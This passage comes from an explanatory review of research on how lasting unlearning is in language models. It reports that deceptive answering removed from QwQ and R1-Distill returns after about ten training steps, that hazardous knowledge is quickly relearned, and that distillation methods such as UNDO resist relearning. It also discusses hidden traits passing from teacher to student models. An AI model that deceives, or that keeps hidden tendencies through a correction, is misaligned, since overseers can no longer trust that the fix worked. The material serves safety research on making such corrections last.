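Researchers test whether a removal lasts by training the treated model again and watching for the old behaviour. Tang and Khanna gave their models ten training steps on the original deceptive answers. In the models treated with PACT, this raised the share of answers that an automatic check flagged as deceptive from 2.9% to 59.3% for QwQ and from 6.8% to 78.6% for R1-Distill. The untreated models' rates on the same questions were 71.1% and 63.1%. Training on ten examples from questions outside the original training set had much the same effect.

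Given the same ten examples, the untreated models began to endorse the false claim on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they hadn't already done so. This suggests that the treated models were recovering an old behaviour more than learning a new one. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because it uses the questions on which the untreated models had resisted the pressure.

Tang and Khanna also simulated this kind of retraining while removing the deception. Adding the simulation to counterfactual distillation kept the deception rate after ten steps down to 4.0% for QwQ and 10.7% for R1-Distill. The protection failed on QwQ after 25 examples, and the treated models followed their instructions even less closely.

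Other kinds of unlearning are also easy to reverse. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), models relearned a memorized secret after one to three training steps on it, whichever part of the weights the researchers had edited. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same level, so the edits gave essentially no protection. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) retrained models for ten passes over data that included the forgotten text. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, models unlearned with RMU rose to 0.999, those with NPO to 0.820 and those with a newer method to 0.752, all from below 0.1. Ten passes could also teach the text to a model that had never seen it, so the speed of relearning is more informative than the final level.

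Resistance to relearning can mean that unlearning damaged the model more broadly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested models after unlearning had been used to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. With two versions of RMU, retraining restored 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects. Some other treated models recovered little, but only because the treatment had severely damaged their general abilities.

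Later training can accidentally reverse a removal. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless text could restore forgotten answers if the text had the same sentence format as those answers, even when it was about different people or things. Text about the original subjects in another format didn't restore them. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests this could happen because unlearning makes the unwanted text less likely but may leave the patterns behind it in place. If miscalibration behaves the same way, training a corrected model on forecasts about another industry could revive its old supplier forecasts. But harmless training doesn't always reverse a removal. After counterfactual distillation, 100 training steps on honest answers to related questions left deception at 2.2% for QwQ and 5.8% for R1-Distill.

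### Distilling the treated model into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can behave as if it had never learned something while its weights still let it relearn that thing quickly. They trained a small model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean. To remove the Korean, they trained it to match the outputs of a model trained only on English, which it did almost perfectly in both languages. When they retrained it on Korean, it still learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. A model that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

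An English-only model isn't available in practice, so they next used ordinary unlearning. They suppressed Korean with each of three methods, then distilled each treated model into a new one that started from random weights. The new models were much harder to retrain, and some came close to the English-only standard. The results were similar when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Distillation helped less when the unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic test, RMU left its model only 62% accurate on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for a method that trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly on unwanted examples.

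Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the treated model and then repairing it by distillation, a method they call UNDO:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × treated weights + *α* × *β* × random noise.

With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a small random amount. The treated model then teaches the damaged copy until the copy recovers at least 95% of the treated model's performance on the skills to keep, or has gone through the training data once. More damage slows the relearning of what was removed but takes longer to repair.

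At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining takes and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. However, Lee and colleagues measured computing in training steps, which leaves out the work of running the teacher during distillation. When the teacher is as large as the student, running it typically adds about a third to the computing per step, which would bring the total to roughly 80% to 107% of retraining. The saving in labels is therefore more certain than the saving in computing. A company that was going to distil its model anyway would need little extra computing.

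The method did less well on a realistic task. To remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used lighter damage and distilled on a dataset 0.015% as large as its original pretraining data. The model relearned the knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some competing methods offered a similar trade-off between slower relearning and lower scores. The researchers suspect that more distillation would have helped.

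### When distillation removes a flaw and when it spreads one

What a student learns from its teacher depends on what the teacher's outputs still contain and on where the student's weights start, so these results need not conflict with the experiments in which students picked up hidden preferences from their teachers. A treated model that no longer writes Korean gives its student almost no Korean to learn from. Knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't affect its outputs can't reach a student that starts with random weights.

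A student that shares the teacher's starting weights may already have the latent knowledge, and it can also pick up hidden traits from unrelated text. A student with fresh weights can still pick up hints in ordinary wording, as the imprinting experiments showed. Passing on a small preference probably takes far less information than passing on a whole language.

| What the teacher's outputs contain | Student's starting weights | Likely result |
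|---|---|---|
| No trace of the flaw | Random | The flaw stays behind |
| No trace of the flaw | Same as the teacher's | The flaw may remain latent and return with training |
| Faint patterns specific to the teacher's weights | Random | Little or no transfer |
| Faint patterns specific to the teacher's weights | Same as the teacher's | The flaw can pass on |
| Hints in ordinary wording | Either | The flaw can pass on |
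| The wrong forecasts themselves | Either | The student copies them |

Partly damaged weights are an intermediate case. In the Gemma experiment, the student kept three-quarters of each weight's value, with no added noise, so it remained closely related to its teacher. The tests measured how fast hazardous knowledge returned, and wouldn't have detected a hidden preference or a bias in forecasts.

A student can also inherit damage from the unlearning. In *DUET* (2026), excessive gradient ascent destroyed much of a teacher's general knowledge, and students that imitated that teacher lost much of theirs too. A company should therefore check the treated model's other abilities before using it as a teacher.

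For the supplier forecasts, the most promising approach would be to retrain the old model until it gives 5%, then distil it into a student model with fresh weights. To test whether the correction lasted, the company could fine-tune the student on ten of the old 1% forecasts and do the same to a model that had never learned them. Both models' forecasts would probably fall, but if the student's fell much faster, some of the old tendency had probably survived.
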